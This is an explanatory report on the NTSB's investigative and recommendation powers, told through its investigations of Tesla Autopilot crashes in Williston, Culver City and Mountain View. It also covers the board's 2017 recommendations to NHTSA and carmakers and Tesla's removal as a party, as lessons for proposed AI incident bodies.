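# Safety investigators who can recommend but not compel: the NTSB, makers of driving automation, and proposed AI incident bodies

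## What the NTSB can and cannot do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, decides what probably caused them and recommends changes that might prevent others. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It cannot write vehicle safety rules or force companies or regulators to follow its recommendations. Since 2016 it has investigated a series of crashes in which a car was steering itself while the driver was supposed to watch the road. People who want a public body to investigate AI incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did) often cite the NTSB as a model, so its record with these cars is useful evidence of how such a body might fare.

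According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the board began in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, and Congress separated it from the department with the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. In the act's findings, Congress explained that the board would have to investigate accidents in industries that other agencies regulate, review those agencies' rules and practices, and publish conclusions that might embarrass them. Congress did not think anybody could do that properly from inside another agency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, belongs to the Department of Transportation, so a board that had stayed there would share a boss with an agency it often has to criticise.

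The president nominates the five board members and the Senate confirms them. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1113, the board sends its budget requests and testimony to Congress and the White House at the same time, and no department may require to vet them first. It is a small organisation, with 416 employees at the end of September 2025 and a budget of about $145 million a year, and it opens more than 1,300 domestic cases annually.

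### Partial automation and its supervisor

Most of the cars in the cases that follow had *partial automation*, or Level 2. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a vehicle that drives itself anywhere). A Level 2 system steers and controls speed. The driver does everything else, including watching the road, spotting hazards, noticing when the automation has failed and taking over. From Level 3 upwards, the system also watches the road, at least under some conditions.

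The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds and conditions for which a maker designed a system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the limits of Ford's BlueCruise. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, and only up to 80 mph. With hands on the wheel, they can use the system on any type of road, at up to 113 mph, provided it can detect the lane markings. Some makers enforce a domain in software, as Ford does for hands-free driving, while others describe the limits in the owner's manual and rely on the driver to stay within them.

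A *driver monitoring system* infers whether the driver is paying attention. One kind measures torque on the steering wheel, which shows little more than that a hand is on it. Another uses a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. The Ford cars in the NTSB's report had both. In the hands-on mode, the first warning came after 15 seconds without torque, and the camera system counted drivers as distracted once they had looked away from the road for more than five seconds straight.

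These systems exist because of *automation complacency*, the decline in people's vigilance when they supervise a machine that usually works. Suppose a driver joins an interstate in the evening and switches on hands-free mode at 70 mph, and for forty minutes the car makes no mistake. She starts to glance at the navigation screen, then to study it. A car has stopped in the lane ahead. At 70 mph she covers about 100 feet every second, so with a five-second limit she travels more than 500 feet before the first alert. The cruise control may not slow the car either, and nothing in the previous forty minutes would have taught her that. In the cars the NTSB examined, Ford designed it to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car and cause unnecessary braking.

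### From the crash to the recommendation

Section 1131 of the U.S. Code requires the NTSB to investigate civil aircraft accidents, but only those highway crashes it "selects in cooperation with a State". Tens of thousands of people die on American roads each year, and the NTSB investigates a tiny fraction of the crashes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the director of its Office of Highway Safety can order an investigation after staff have assessed the initial facts. Because the board chooses which crashes to investigate, the number of its investigations can't be used to estimate how often driving automation fails.

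An NTSB investigation takes priority over any other federal one, unless the Attorney General sees signs of an intentional crime, in which case the FBI takes the lead. NHTSA may still run its own inquiry into the same crash, but it must give the NTSB the results and may not take part in deciding the probable cause.

The NTSB sends a "go team" to a major accident under an investigator-in-charge, who divides the work among groups. One group might examine the vehicle and its recorded data, another the road, and another the driver. An NTSB investigator chairs each group. Every member signs the group's field notes and writes in any objection the group could not settle. Many members are employees of the companies and agencies involved, an arrangement known as the party system.

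A party is an organisation whose staff, products or activities were involved in the accident and which can lend technical people. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the agency uses parties because it has to stretch a staff of about 400. Another reason, when software was steering the car, is that the maker's engineers may be the only people who know what a logged value means. Representatives sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids a party to withhold anything relevant. A party may not send lawyers or insurers, and it may not comment publicly on possible findings until the board has adopted its report. A company that conducts an internal review of the crash must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over what it found. The NTSB can expel a party that breaks these terms.

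The rules confine parties to fact-finding, which partly addresses the concern that a company could end up helping to investigate itself. Parties may submit proposed findings, probable cause and recommendations in writing, but only NTSB staff do the analysis. In return, a party learns early what went wrong and can start on a repair, and its engineers can object to factual errors before publication. A company that loses party status loses these benefits but remains subject to subpoena. The threat of expulsion is therefore weaker against a company that would rather talk to the press.

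NHTSA, too, joins a car investigation only if the NTSB invites it, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, is automatically a party to aviation investigations.

The NTSB puts the factual reports into a docket, an online file that anyone can read. Staff then draft a final report, and in a major case the five members discuss it and vote at a public meeting. They adopt findings, recommendations and a *probable cause*, a formal statement of why the accident happened that usually lists contributing factors separately. For a 2024 Ford crash in San Antonio, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the distracted driver's failure to respond to a stationary vehicle, and listed the inability of the car's systems to detect that vehicle as a contributing factor.

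Such wording does not clear the maker, because the board may recommend changes on matters other than the probable cause. In the Ford report, it asked the company to redesign its driver monitoring. The board can also issue recommendations before an investigation ends and mark them urgent. Each recommendation has a named recipient and a number. In H-22-22, the twenty-second highway recommendation of 2022, the board asked NHTSA to require alcohol detection in new cars.

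The NTSB then grades the recipient's response. The grades below follow the NTSB's *Status Explanation* and, for open grades, an archived 2008 copy of its *status definitions*. The last row appears in a 2016 copy of the NTSB list.

| Recommendation status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Open, Await Response | The recipient has not yet sent a usable answer |
| Open, Acceptable Response | The recipient's plan would satisfy the recommendation, but the work is unfinished |
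| Open, Acceptable Alternate Response | A different plan would meet the same objective, but the work is unfinished |
| Open, Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB wants it to reconsider |
| Closed, Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the NTSB had in mind |
| Closed, Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the NTSB recommended |
| Closed, Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the objective another way |
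| Closed, Unacceptable Action | The recipient disagrees or has missed the time goals, and the NTSB sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed, Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied |

The NTSB can close a recommendation without the problem being solved. It can also rate a response acceptable before the recipient has finished acting on it, so a recommendation can stay at "Open, Acceptable Response" for years while the hazard remains on the road.

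### Power over evidence

The board's strongest powers are for gathering facts. Under section 1134 of the U.S. Code, an investigator who shows credentials and a written notice may enter the place where a crash happened or where the wreckage is. The investigator may also inspect any record related to the investigation, including electronic records, and examine or test any vehicle. Only the board decides who performs a test and who may watch. Section 1113 lets the board subpoena witnesses and documents. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the board can sue in a federal district court, which can order them to comply and punish them for contempt if they still refuse.

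The NTSB's most useful power for investigating automated cars dates from May 2024, when Congress expressly authorized it to require recorded information from a manufacturer, its suppliers or its parent company. Under the same subsection, the board can require whatever it needs to read and interpret the recording, as well as design specifications for its own physics-based simulations of the accident. A car's log may be of little use without the information needed to interpret it, because the values may be in a format that only the manufacturer understands. Companies cannot withhold any of this information as a trade secret. The NTSB may publish confidential commercial information if a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause depends on it, after giving the company at least ten days' notice.

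NTSB investigators can collect only the data that a car recorded, and the board complained in its Ford report that no federal rule requires makers to record what a partial automation system was doing. If a carmaker withholds records, going to court takes time, and none of the civil penalties in the board's statute apply. Those penalties mostly concern aircraft accidents and were capped at $1,850 in the 2022 regulations.

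Under section 1154 of the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of a board report on an accident as evidence in a civil suit for damages arising from it. This fits the investigations, which the regulations describe as fact-finding "with no adverse parties" and which do not assign blame. The usual defence of the rule is that companies and witnesses speak more freely to investigators when the report cannot be used against them in such a suit. The rule also keeps the board from, in effect, deciding crash lawsuits.

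Under the board's regulations, the bar on using its reports in civil lawsuits covers only the report that contains the analysis and probable cause. Litigants can still use the investigators' factual reports, and the party certificate states that facts from an investigation may be used in litigation. A family suing a carmaker can therefore use the data in the docket, but needs its own experts to argue what the data mean. An adverse finding by the board has no direct legal consequence for the carmaker.

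### Power over answers

The law treats recommendations to the government and to private companies differently. Under section 1135 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must respond to the board formally in writing within 90 days of each recommendation, stating whether the Secretary intends to adopt it in full, in part or not at all. The Secretary must also provide a timetable for anything to be adopted and detailed reasons for any refusal. The board must publish both the recommendation and the response in a free public database. NHTSA is an agency of the Department and exercises powers that Congress gave to the Secretary, so a recommendation to NHTSA is effectively a recommendation to the Secretary.

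The Secretary can satisfy this duty by refusing a recommendation and giving reasons. Section 1135 sets no penalty for a late reply or a missed timetable. For airline operations, the Secretary must also report each year to Congress and the board on recommendations that the Department has refused or not finished, and explain any missed deadline. The section requires no such report for highways, and in 2024 Congress repealed a separate requirement for yearly reports on regulatory status.

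Private companies have no such duty, because section 1135 names only the Secretary. The closest equivalent is in section 1113, which lets the board order written answers to its questions once it has announced an inquiry in the government's official gazette. It can send that order to federal agencies, state and local authorities, and anyone "transporting individuals or property in commerce". A company running a robotaxi service would probably count, but one that only builds and sells cars is not on the list. The board might still subpoena records during an investigation from a maker that had not responded, but that would not oblige the maker to take a position on a recommendation.

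The NTSB can only ask carmakers to respond to its recommendations. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* begins its advice to recipients with "Please respond" and requests an answer from every recipient within 90 days, or 30 for an urgent recommendation, and an update at least once a year after that.

### Power over changes

The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations. It states in its budget request that it may not regulate transportation equipment, personnel or operations, or begin enforcement action. If a recipient declines a recommendation, the board can write again, repeat the recommendation in its next report, lower the grade it gives the recipient's response, testify to Congress and talk to reporters.

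Recipients often act on the NTSB's recommendations. The agency had issued 15,682 by September 2025, and it credits them with many safety features now common in aircraft, trains and cars. This account comes from a document asking Congress for funding, though outsiders can check individual cases in the public database. In 2025, the NTSB closed 67 recommendations as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. These figures exclude recommendations that are still open, and they combine airlines, railways, state governments and carmakers, whose reasons for complying differ considerably.

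### What NHTSA can do instead

NHTSA has the powers that the board lacks, under legislation dating from 1966. It writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which bind every maker. It can demand information and documents from a company, which faces civil penalties if it fails to answer. If NHTSA finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, it can order the maker to notify owners and repair the cars for free, although makers usually agree to a recall before NHTSA orders one. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required makers to report certain crashes involving driving automation, under a Standing General Order.

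American makers certify that their own vehicles meet every standard that applies. NHTSA may test or investigate a vehicle afterwards, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale. (In the European Union, an authority approves each type of vehicle first.) Where no standard covers a feature, the maker has nothing to certify and can sell it without any federal safety review. Partial automation has largely been in that position. In March 2026, about a decade after its first investigation of this kind, the NTSB was still asking NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in cars with partial automation, and asking the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how makers should design such systems.

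This leaves the board with two possible recipients for a recommendation about driving automation, NHTSA and the system's maker. NHTSA can bind the whole industry and must reply, but it may refuse, and writing a federal standard takes years. A maker can often change its own software within months, but it is free to ignore the recommendation.

Tesla's dealings with NHTSA and the NTSB in October 2021 show how much the difference in the agencies' legal power can matter. Krisher (2021), in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*, reported for the Associated Press that NHTSA had sent Tesla an 11-page demand for information about Autopilot. Tesla filed a partial response by the Friday deadline and asked the agency to keep all of it confidential. The following Monday, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy wrote to Tesla chief executive Elon Musk about recommendations that the board had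 sent four years earlier and Tesla had not answered.

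## The 2016 Williston crash and the first recommendations

The recommendations in Homendy's letter arose from a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a 40-year-old man was driving a Tesla Model S east on US Highway 27A on a clear, dry afternoon, at 74 mph in a 65 mph zone. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering within the lane. An oncoming truck turned left across his side of the highway, towards a local road. The car struck the side of the trailer and passed underneath, and the impact tore off the car's roof. The car continued for about 910 feet and broke a utility pole along the way. The driver died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

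Both drivers had time to avoid the collision. The highway is straight there, and the NTSB calculated that they could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The car's log shows no braking or steering by its driver. His last recorded action, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph. The car did not brake either. Tesla had designed the car's emergency braking to respond to vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the system did not register the trailer crossing ahead of it.

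At that point US-27A has two lanes each way and a 60-foot median, but side roads and driveways open straight onto it. In the owner's manual, Tesla told drivers to pay full attention while using Autosteer, its automatic steering, and to use it only on highways and limited-access roads. Traffic joins and leaves a limited-access road by ramps, so nothing crosses it. The software did not enforce the road restriction, and a driver could switch Autopilot on almost anywhere with clear lane markings. The software already used map data to identify the type of road and cap the car's speed accordingly. Autopilot would go no more than 5 mph over the limit on the undivided two-lane road where the trip began, but up to 90 mph on US-27A.

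Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA, and the NTSB learned the circumstances only when NHTSA opened an inquiry on 28 June. By the time the NTSB's team set out on 13 July, the truck was back in use and the trailer had gone to a salvage yard. The truck driver refused an interview. Investigators therefore relied heavily on the car's log, and nearly everything known about how the driver used Autopilot that day came through Tesla, which was a party to the investigation. No commercial tool could read the log, so Tesla extracted the data with its own software and gave the NTSB 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash.

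### Steering torque as a measure of attention

The trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. During those 37 minutes, the car detected torque from the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. The longest stretch between alerts with no hands detected was nearly six minutes.

Above 45 mph, the car's software displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" after one to five minutes without torque on the steering wheel. If the driver did not respond, it sounded a chime, then a louder chime, then displayed a last message, and finally slowed the car to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on. Touching the wheel reset the sequence, with no limit on the number of resets. At 45 mph or below, the car gave no warning except on sharper curves. On this trip, the driver got the first message seven times and let the sequence continue to the first chime six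 times, but never to the louder one. This pattern fits a driver who put a hand on the wheel when prompted and then took it off again.

The log can understate how long the driver's hands were on the wheel. In its report on a later Tesla crash, *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the NTSB recorded Tesla's explanation that a light touch sometimes does not register. A driver watching the road closely with two fingers on the rim could therefore be logged as having no hands on the wheel.

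The opposite error, treating a distracted driver as attentive, is more dangerous. Driving is mostly visual, yet a driver reading a phone with one hand resting on the wheel passes the test. The NTSB concluded that steering-wheel torque was a poor proxy for engagement and that Autopilot's driver monitoring did not work. It cited research on automation complacency going back to the early 1990s.

Tesla's system also waited at least a minute before showing the first message, and a car at 74 mph covers about 1.2 miles in that time. The truck driver and the car driver were in view of each other for only about 10 seconds, so even a perfect hand sensor would probably not have triggered a message in that time. Rules already agreed in Europe, which the NTSB expected to take effect in early 2018, required a visual warning after 15 seconds of hands-off driving and deactivation after a minute. A different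 kind of sensor was also coming in the 2018 Cadillac CT6, which had an infrared camera on the steering column that tracked the driver's head.

The weakness of torque data also limits the NTSB's own case, because the log does not record where the driver was looking. Phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash, but the phone and one of his laptops were too damaged to examine conclusively. The board said it could not determine why he was inattentive. The better evidence of his inattention is that he did not react when a truck crossed in front of him in daylight.

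### The probable cause

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's "inattention due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also listed Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor. The design had let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings.

This wording gives Tesla an indirect role in the crash, because its design contributed to the overreliance that produced the inattention. Most of the blame, in the ordinary sense of the word, stays with the Tesla driver and the truck driver, who had turned across oncoming traffic. (The truck driver also had traces of marijuana in his blood, but the board could not tell whether it had impaired him.) Yet the board made no recommendation to truck drivers. It addressed the design, which engineers could change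 and which every other car of the same kind would share.

Board member Christopher Hart explained the reasoning more bluntly in a concurring statement, which chairman Robert Sumwalt joined. Few owners read the manual, he wrote, and those who do may forget it or want to see how far they can push the car. Tesla's warning might not have deterred even a careful reader, because US-27A is arguably a highway. Airline pilots know they are still needed when an autopilot is on, but members of the public might take the name "Autopilot" to mean they could stop paying attention. Hart also objected to the way Tesla and some other makers stopped the car in a traffic lane if the driver was unresponsive, because another vehicle might hit it.

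### NHTSA's inquiry into the same crash

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation closed its inquiry on 19 January 2017, almost eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, and identified no defect.

In a letter to Tesla the previous July, NHTSA (2016) had said its purpose was to examine the emergency braking and any other crash-avoidance systems in use at the time. Much of the work therefore concerned those systems. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) reports that staff tested a Tesla and a comparable Mercedes on a track. Both avoided a collision in most of the rear-end scenarios, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing its path. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen carmakers, none of which said it had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in any model up to 2016. Tesla's system had therefore worked as designed and was no worse than its competitors'.

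NHTSA also examined driver behaviour. Under a 1975 appeals court decision about General Motors wheels, a risk from owners' misuse can be a defect if the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. In NHTSA's reconstruction of the Williston crash, the truck was visible for at least seven seconds, and the agency called distractions longer than that "uncommon, but foreseeable". It then ordered Tesla to explain what misuse it had considered. Tesla's engineers had considered drivers who stopped paying attention, fell asleep or used Autopilot on unsuitable roads, and had tested and added safeguards. NHTSA concluded that these safeguards appeared to deal with any unreasonable risk.

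The NTSB later criticised this conclusion. In its 2020 report, the board wrote that NHTSA had described the steering-wheel monitor without evaluating whether it kept drivers engaged. NHTSA had examined how Tesla planned for misuse but not how much misuse was occurring, although Tesla's stored driving logs could have helped show this. It had also noted that Autopilot would run on any type of road, but had not analysed what was likely to happen if people kept using it that way.

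The two agencies agreed on most of the facts but asked different questions about them. NHTSA asked whether the cars had a defect, and could reasonably answer no because the braking performed as designed and rival systems had the same limits. The NTSB asked what had let this crash happen and what might prevent the next one. For that purpose, a system that performs as designed can still be the problem, and the limits shared by all the braking systems are a reason to keep cars like this off roads with crossing traffic.

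Their legal positions explain some of the difference. NHTSA must be ready to defend a defect finding against the manufacturer in court, whereas the NTSB can work from a plausible account of how a design encouraged a driver's mistake. But the law allowed NHTSA to ask the broader question. Its 2016 enforcement guidance stated that a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it fails to account for a distracted driver who has to take over.

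NHTSA also stated that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect existed, and it reserved the right to return to the subject. That caveat was easy to overlook beside NHTSA's calculation, in the same document, that the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer.

The number is weak evidence for the effect of automatic steering. It compares all miles driven before installation with all those driven afterwards, whether or not Autopilot was switched on. Only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation. Tesla was also updating other safety features at the same time, so the comparison could not have isolated the effect of automatic steering even if every mile had been counted correctly. Outside researchers sued the Department of Transportation under the Freedom of Information Act to examine the data, and disputed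 the claim in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*. They wrote that neither the NHTSA investigator nor the reviewer responded to invitations to discuss their findings.

### The 2017 recommendations

The NTSB sent its recommendations on 28 September 2017. H-17-41 and H-17-42 went to the six companies it had identified as selling Level 2 systems: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo. The letters collected in the NTSB's *New Safety Recommendations* include one to Volvo Group North America, a truck maker, but the corrected report that the board issued two weeks later names Volvo Car USA. The last column of the table below gives the grades that the NTSB assigned in its 2020 report or had assigned earlier and left in place.

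| Number | Recipient | What the NTSB recommended | Position in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-17-37 | Department of Transportation | Define the data needed to understand what an automated system was doing in a crash | Open, Unacceptable Response |
| H-17-38 | NHTSA | Develop a method to verify that makers' safeguards confine Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for | Open, Unacceptable Response |
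| H-17-39 | NHTSA | Use the department's definitions as a benchmark for new cars, with the data readily available to investigators | Open, Unacceptable Response |
| H-17-40 | NHTSA | Set a standard reporting format, and require makers to report incidents, crashes and miles driven with automation on | Open, Unacceptable Response |
| H-17-41 | Six carmakers | Limit each system to the conditions it was designed for | Five replied; for Tesla, Open, Unacceptable Response |
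| H-17-42 | Six carmakers | Sense the driver's engagement more effectively, and alert the driver when it is lacking | Five replied; for Tesla, Open, Unacceptable Response |

The NTSB made its data recommendations because its investigators had depended on Tesla for data. A 2006 federal rule lists 15 items that a car's crash recorder must capture, if the maker chooses to fit one. The NTSB wrote that those items could not show even who or what was controlling an automated car. It intended H-17-37 and H-17-39 to make every new car with automation record that information and to give investigators direct access to it. H-17-40 addressed how often crashes happen. A crash count means little without the number of miles people drove with the system on, and NHTSA's 40% calculation lacked that figure.

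In H-17-41, the board let each maker decide where its system should work and asked that the software enforce that decision. The request was technically modest, since Tesla's cars could already identify the type of road they were on. After the crash, Tesla began using that information to time its warnings as well as to cap speed.

But a maker that writes its own limits can write them loosely. Tesla's manual referred to limited-access roads, which would exclude the part of US-27A where the driver died. NHTSA recorded a different description from the company, that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings. US-27A has a divider at that point, so software that enforced the second description would have allowed Autopilot at the fatal junction, though it would have blocked it on the two-lane road earlier in the trip. H-17-41 could have prevented this crash only if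 Tesla had also chosen the stricter limit.

H-17-42 has a similar gap. The NTSB did not specify a camera, a maximum time a driver could look away from the road, or a test that a system had to pass. The phrase "more effectively" leaves engineers free to find a good method, but it also means two people could read the same reply from a carmaker and disagree about whether it was good enough.

Recommendation H-17-38 would have made the others checkable. If NHTSA had developed a method for verifying safeguards, someone outside the company could have taken a car to a road the system was not designed for and tested whether the system would not turn on there.

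### What the recipients answered

NHTSA (2018) replied on 7 February 2018, about six weeks after the 90-day deadline. On H-17-38, it wrote that it had "no current plans" to develop a verification method, but said it would use its enforcement powers if it found a trend of defects or a system that failed to perform as designed. It asked the NTSB to close the recommendation as acceptable. The NTSB graded the response unacceptable that August and kept the recommendation open.

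NHTSA was more accommodating about data. Three days after the NTSB adopted its report, NHTSA asked SAE International to help develop industry standards for what cars should record. It preferred makers to comply voluntarily until the industry agreed on those standards. The NTSB initially graded the replies on H-17-39 and H-17-40 as acceptable, but lowered both grades in 2020 because neither NHTSA nor the department had taken any substantive action in more than two years.

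The grade for H-17-37 is odd because the NTSB wrote in 2020 that the department had never responded, although NHTSA had answered that recommendation too in its letter, explaining that the Secretary's office had assigned it the job. An undated NHTSA list of open recommendations includes all four from Williston and one from 1999 about motorcoach windows. The NTSB closed the data recommendations in 2026.

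Tesla was the only carmaker that did not formally respond. The NTSB wrote that the other five had replied to both H-17-41 and H-17-42, and that their replies to H-17-41 described steps they were taking to address the issue. Claims Journal (2020) reported that makers including Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW had told the board how their systems kept drivers engaged, and that the board found these responses acceptable.

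An acceptable grade of this kind is weak evidence about the cars. In its letters, the NTSB asked each company to describe the actions it had "taken or intend to take", so a company could earn a good grade by presenting a plan or explaining a system it already sold. A good grade for an existing system would be fair if the system met the recommendation, but then the recommendation would not have changed anything.

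The word "acceptable" also does not show whether the work was finished, since both open and closed recommendations can carry it. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives a closing date of September 2024 for H-17-43, in which the board asked two trade associations to tell their members about operating limits. It gives none for H-17-41 or H-17-42. Some of the five companies may therefore still have had unfinished work seven years later, although the board can close a recommendation for one recipient and leave it open for another.

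The limited evidence about the industry as a whole is not encouraging. In 2017 the NTSB listed other cars that used steering torque to measure driver engagement, one from each of the five companies that replied: an Infiniti (Nissan's luxury brand), a Mercedes, a BMW, an Audi (part of Volkswagen) and a Volvo. In 2020 it wrote that many makers still measured engagement by hands on the wheel, and that the type and timing of alerts varied widely. It did not say which of the five had moved to a better measure. This evidence does not show whether any of them changed a car because of the recommendations.

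Checking a company's safeguards would not be difficult. A tester could take the same model from before and after 2017 to an undivided road with driveways and try to switch the system on. On a closed track, the tester could rest a hand on the wheel, look down and time the first alert. But NHTSA had declined to develop a method of verification, and the NTSB examines vehicles as part of its investigations, so the board was likely to learn how well the safeguards worked only after a crash.

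The NTSB had better evidence of changes at Tesla, the company that had not replied, because it was investigating crashes of Tesla cars. In September 2016, a year before the recommendations, Tesla sent its cars a software update that shortened the time before the first warning. On divided or limited-access roads, at speeds above 45 mph, the first warning now came after two minutes, or three if the car was behind another vehicle. Three warnings in one trip would disable Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The Williston driver received seven, so under that rule he would probably have lost Autopilot before he reached the truck. The NTSB noted these changes but still sent Tesla both recommendations, because the car still measured steering-wheel torque and Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings.

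## The Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes and Tesla's silence

The NTSB investigated three of the crashes that Teslas had with Autopilot on in the 18 months after the board sent its 2017 recommendations. Tesla gave the investigators logs, video and answers to technical questions, but it never formally responded to the recommendations.

The first of the three crashes, which caused no reported injuries, happened on 22 January 2018 on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. A Model S was following another vehicle in slow traffic, and a fire truck was parked across the lane ahead with its emergency lights flashing. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the vehicle in front moved over to go around the truck. With no vehicle ahead to follow, the Tesla sped up from 21 mph towards the 80 mph its driver had set, and hit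 the fire truck at 31 mph. The driver had been having coffee and a bagel. In 29 minutes of Autopilot use, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds. It gave him no hands-on reminder in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, because below 25 mph the software allowed ten minutes without a reminder.

### Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was driving a Model X to work on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California. Autopilot was following another car at about 65 mph, with the cruise speed set to 75. An exit lane split off to the left ahead of him. A *gore*, a widening triangle of pavement closed to traffic, separated that lane from Huang's and had a concrete barrier at its far end.

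The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's log. About 5.9 seconds before the impact, and 560 feet from the barrier, Autosteer steered the car left into the triangular gore. Two seconds later the car was in the middle of the gore and no longer detected a vehicle in front, so the cruise control began to accelerate from 62 mph. The car hit the end of the barrier at 71 mph. Huang, who had not braked or steered, died in hospital that afternoon. The car had not warned him that it was leaving its lane, and its emergency braking did not respond because Tesla had designed it to recognise vehicles.

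Investigators never established exactly why the car steered left. The painted line on the right of the gore was worn and harder to see than the one on the left. Tesla's engineers thought the software had probably lost track of the lane for a moment or followed the clearer line. The sun was also low and shining towards the camera, but investigators who drove the same stretch at the same time of day could see the lines easily.

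A strategy game was open in the foreground on Huang's phone when he crashed, and the phone was using data at a rate typical of online play. According to logs, the same game was active during his commute on each of the four previous mornings, each time with Autopilot on. Investigators could not tell from the logs whether he was holding the phone just before the crash. The board concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

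Huang also knew that Autopilot had trouble at this spot. Four days before the crash, he had texted a friend that it "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". Investigators went through 15 days of his car's logs and found two similar swerves, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected the steering within two seconds.

Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes when the car crashed. Early in that stretch, the car displayed two reminders to hold the wheel and sounded one chime. It gave no alerts in the last 15 minutes, although the driver's hands were repeatedly off the wheel for more than ten seconds at a time. When the car was following another vehicle on that road, the software waited three minutes before giving the first reminder.

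After Williston, the board had listed Autopilot's design only as a contributing factor. In the Mountain View case, it included the system's steering in the probable cause, along with Huang's failure to respond because of distraction and overreliance. The change makes sense because the car created the danger at Mountain View, whereas a truck driver had created it at Williston. The board again named the ineffective driver monitoring as a contributing factor.

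Huang would most likely have survived if the steel cushion in front of the barrier had been intact. It was designed to collapse and absorb the force of a crash, but 11 days earlier another car had crushed it in a crash at more than 75 mph, which that driver survived. The California Highway Patrol did not report the damage, and the state transport department had not yet replaced the cushion. In August 2019 the NTSB recommended that the state guarantee timely repairs. By December, California had revised its crash report form and arranged for contractors who could repair such equipment within 48 hours of a call. The board graded the response acceptable.

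### Tesla's removal from the investigation

Tesla began publishing its own account of the crash within four days. Fortune's *The Tesla Autopilot Crash Investigation* (2018) lists the statements by date. On 27 March the company blamed the damaged barrier for the severity of the crash. On 30 March it disclosed that Autopilot had been on, that the car had reminded Huang more than once earlier in the trip to hold the wheel, once with a sound, and that it had not detected his hands in the six seconds before the crash. Tesla was a party to the investigation and had agreed not to release such information. An NTSB spokesman said the agency was unhappy about the release. Musk replied on Twitter that he respected the NTSB a lot, but that it was "an advisory body" and that Tesla would always release critical crash data immediately.

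The NTSB (2018) gave its account of what followed in a letter from chairman Robert Sumwalt to Musk on 12 April. Sumwalt had phoned Musk on 6 April and warned him that the board typically removes parties that break the rules. Musk replied that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April, Tesla issued another statement without consulting the board. It said the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention, "despite the car providing multiple warnings to do so". On 11 April, Sumwalt told Musk by phone that Tesla was no longer a party to the investigation.

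Tesla maintained that it had left by choice. In a statement carried by KQED (2018), the company said the NTSB had threatened to remove it if it made any more statements during an investigation lasting 12 to 24 months. It said it had therefore withdrawn on 10 April and spoken out to correct misleading claims about Autopilot. It accused the board of leaking partial information to the media while silencing Tesla, and of caring more about headlines than safety. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that Tesla withdrew to pre-empt its removal, which fits both accounts reasonably well. Neither side disputed that Tesla left because it wanted to keep making public statements, which a party to an investigation may not do.

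Tesla had a fair complaint about the delay. The board adopted its report 23 months after the crash, a long time for a company to stay silent while newspapers discuss whether its product killed someone. Parts of what Tesla published held up, including the six seconds in which no hands were detected on the wheel and the importance of the damaged barrier. But the line about "multiple warnings" shows why the board has the rule. Readers could easily have thought the car had warned Huang about the barrier. The car had reminded him to hold the wheel more than 15 minutes earlier, and it gave no alert as it steered him towards the barrier.

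The NTSB rarely removes a party from an investigation. KQED cited a 2014 case in which the board removed both UPS and a pilots' union from a cargo plane crash investigation after each commented publicly. According to KTVU's *In rare move, NTSB removes Tesla as party*, the agency described participation as "a privilege".

The board lost little evidence. It could still have issued subpoenas, and Tesla's legal department kept answering the investigators' technical questions. Tesla also remained involved in the Culver City investigation. After the Delray Beach crash the following year, Tesla supplied the car's log, a 26-page report from the crash recorder and video from the forward camera.

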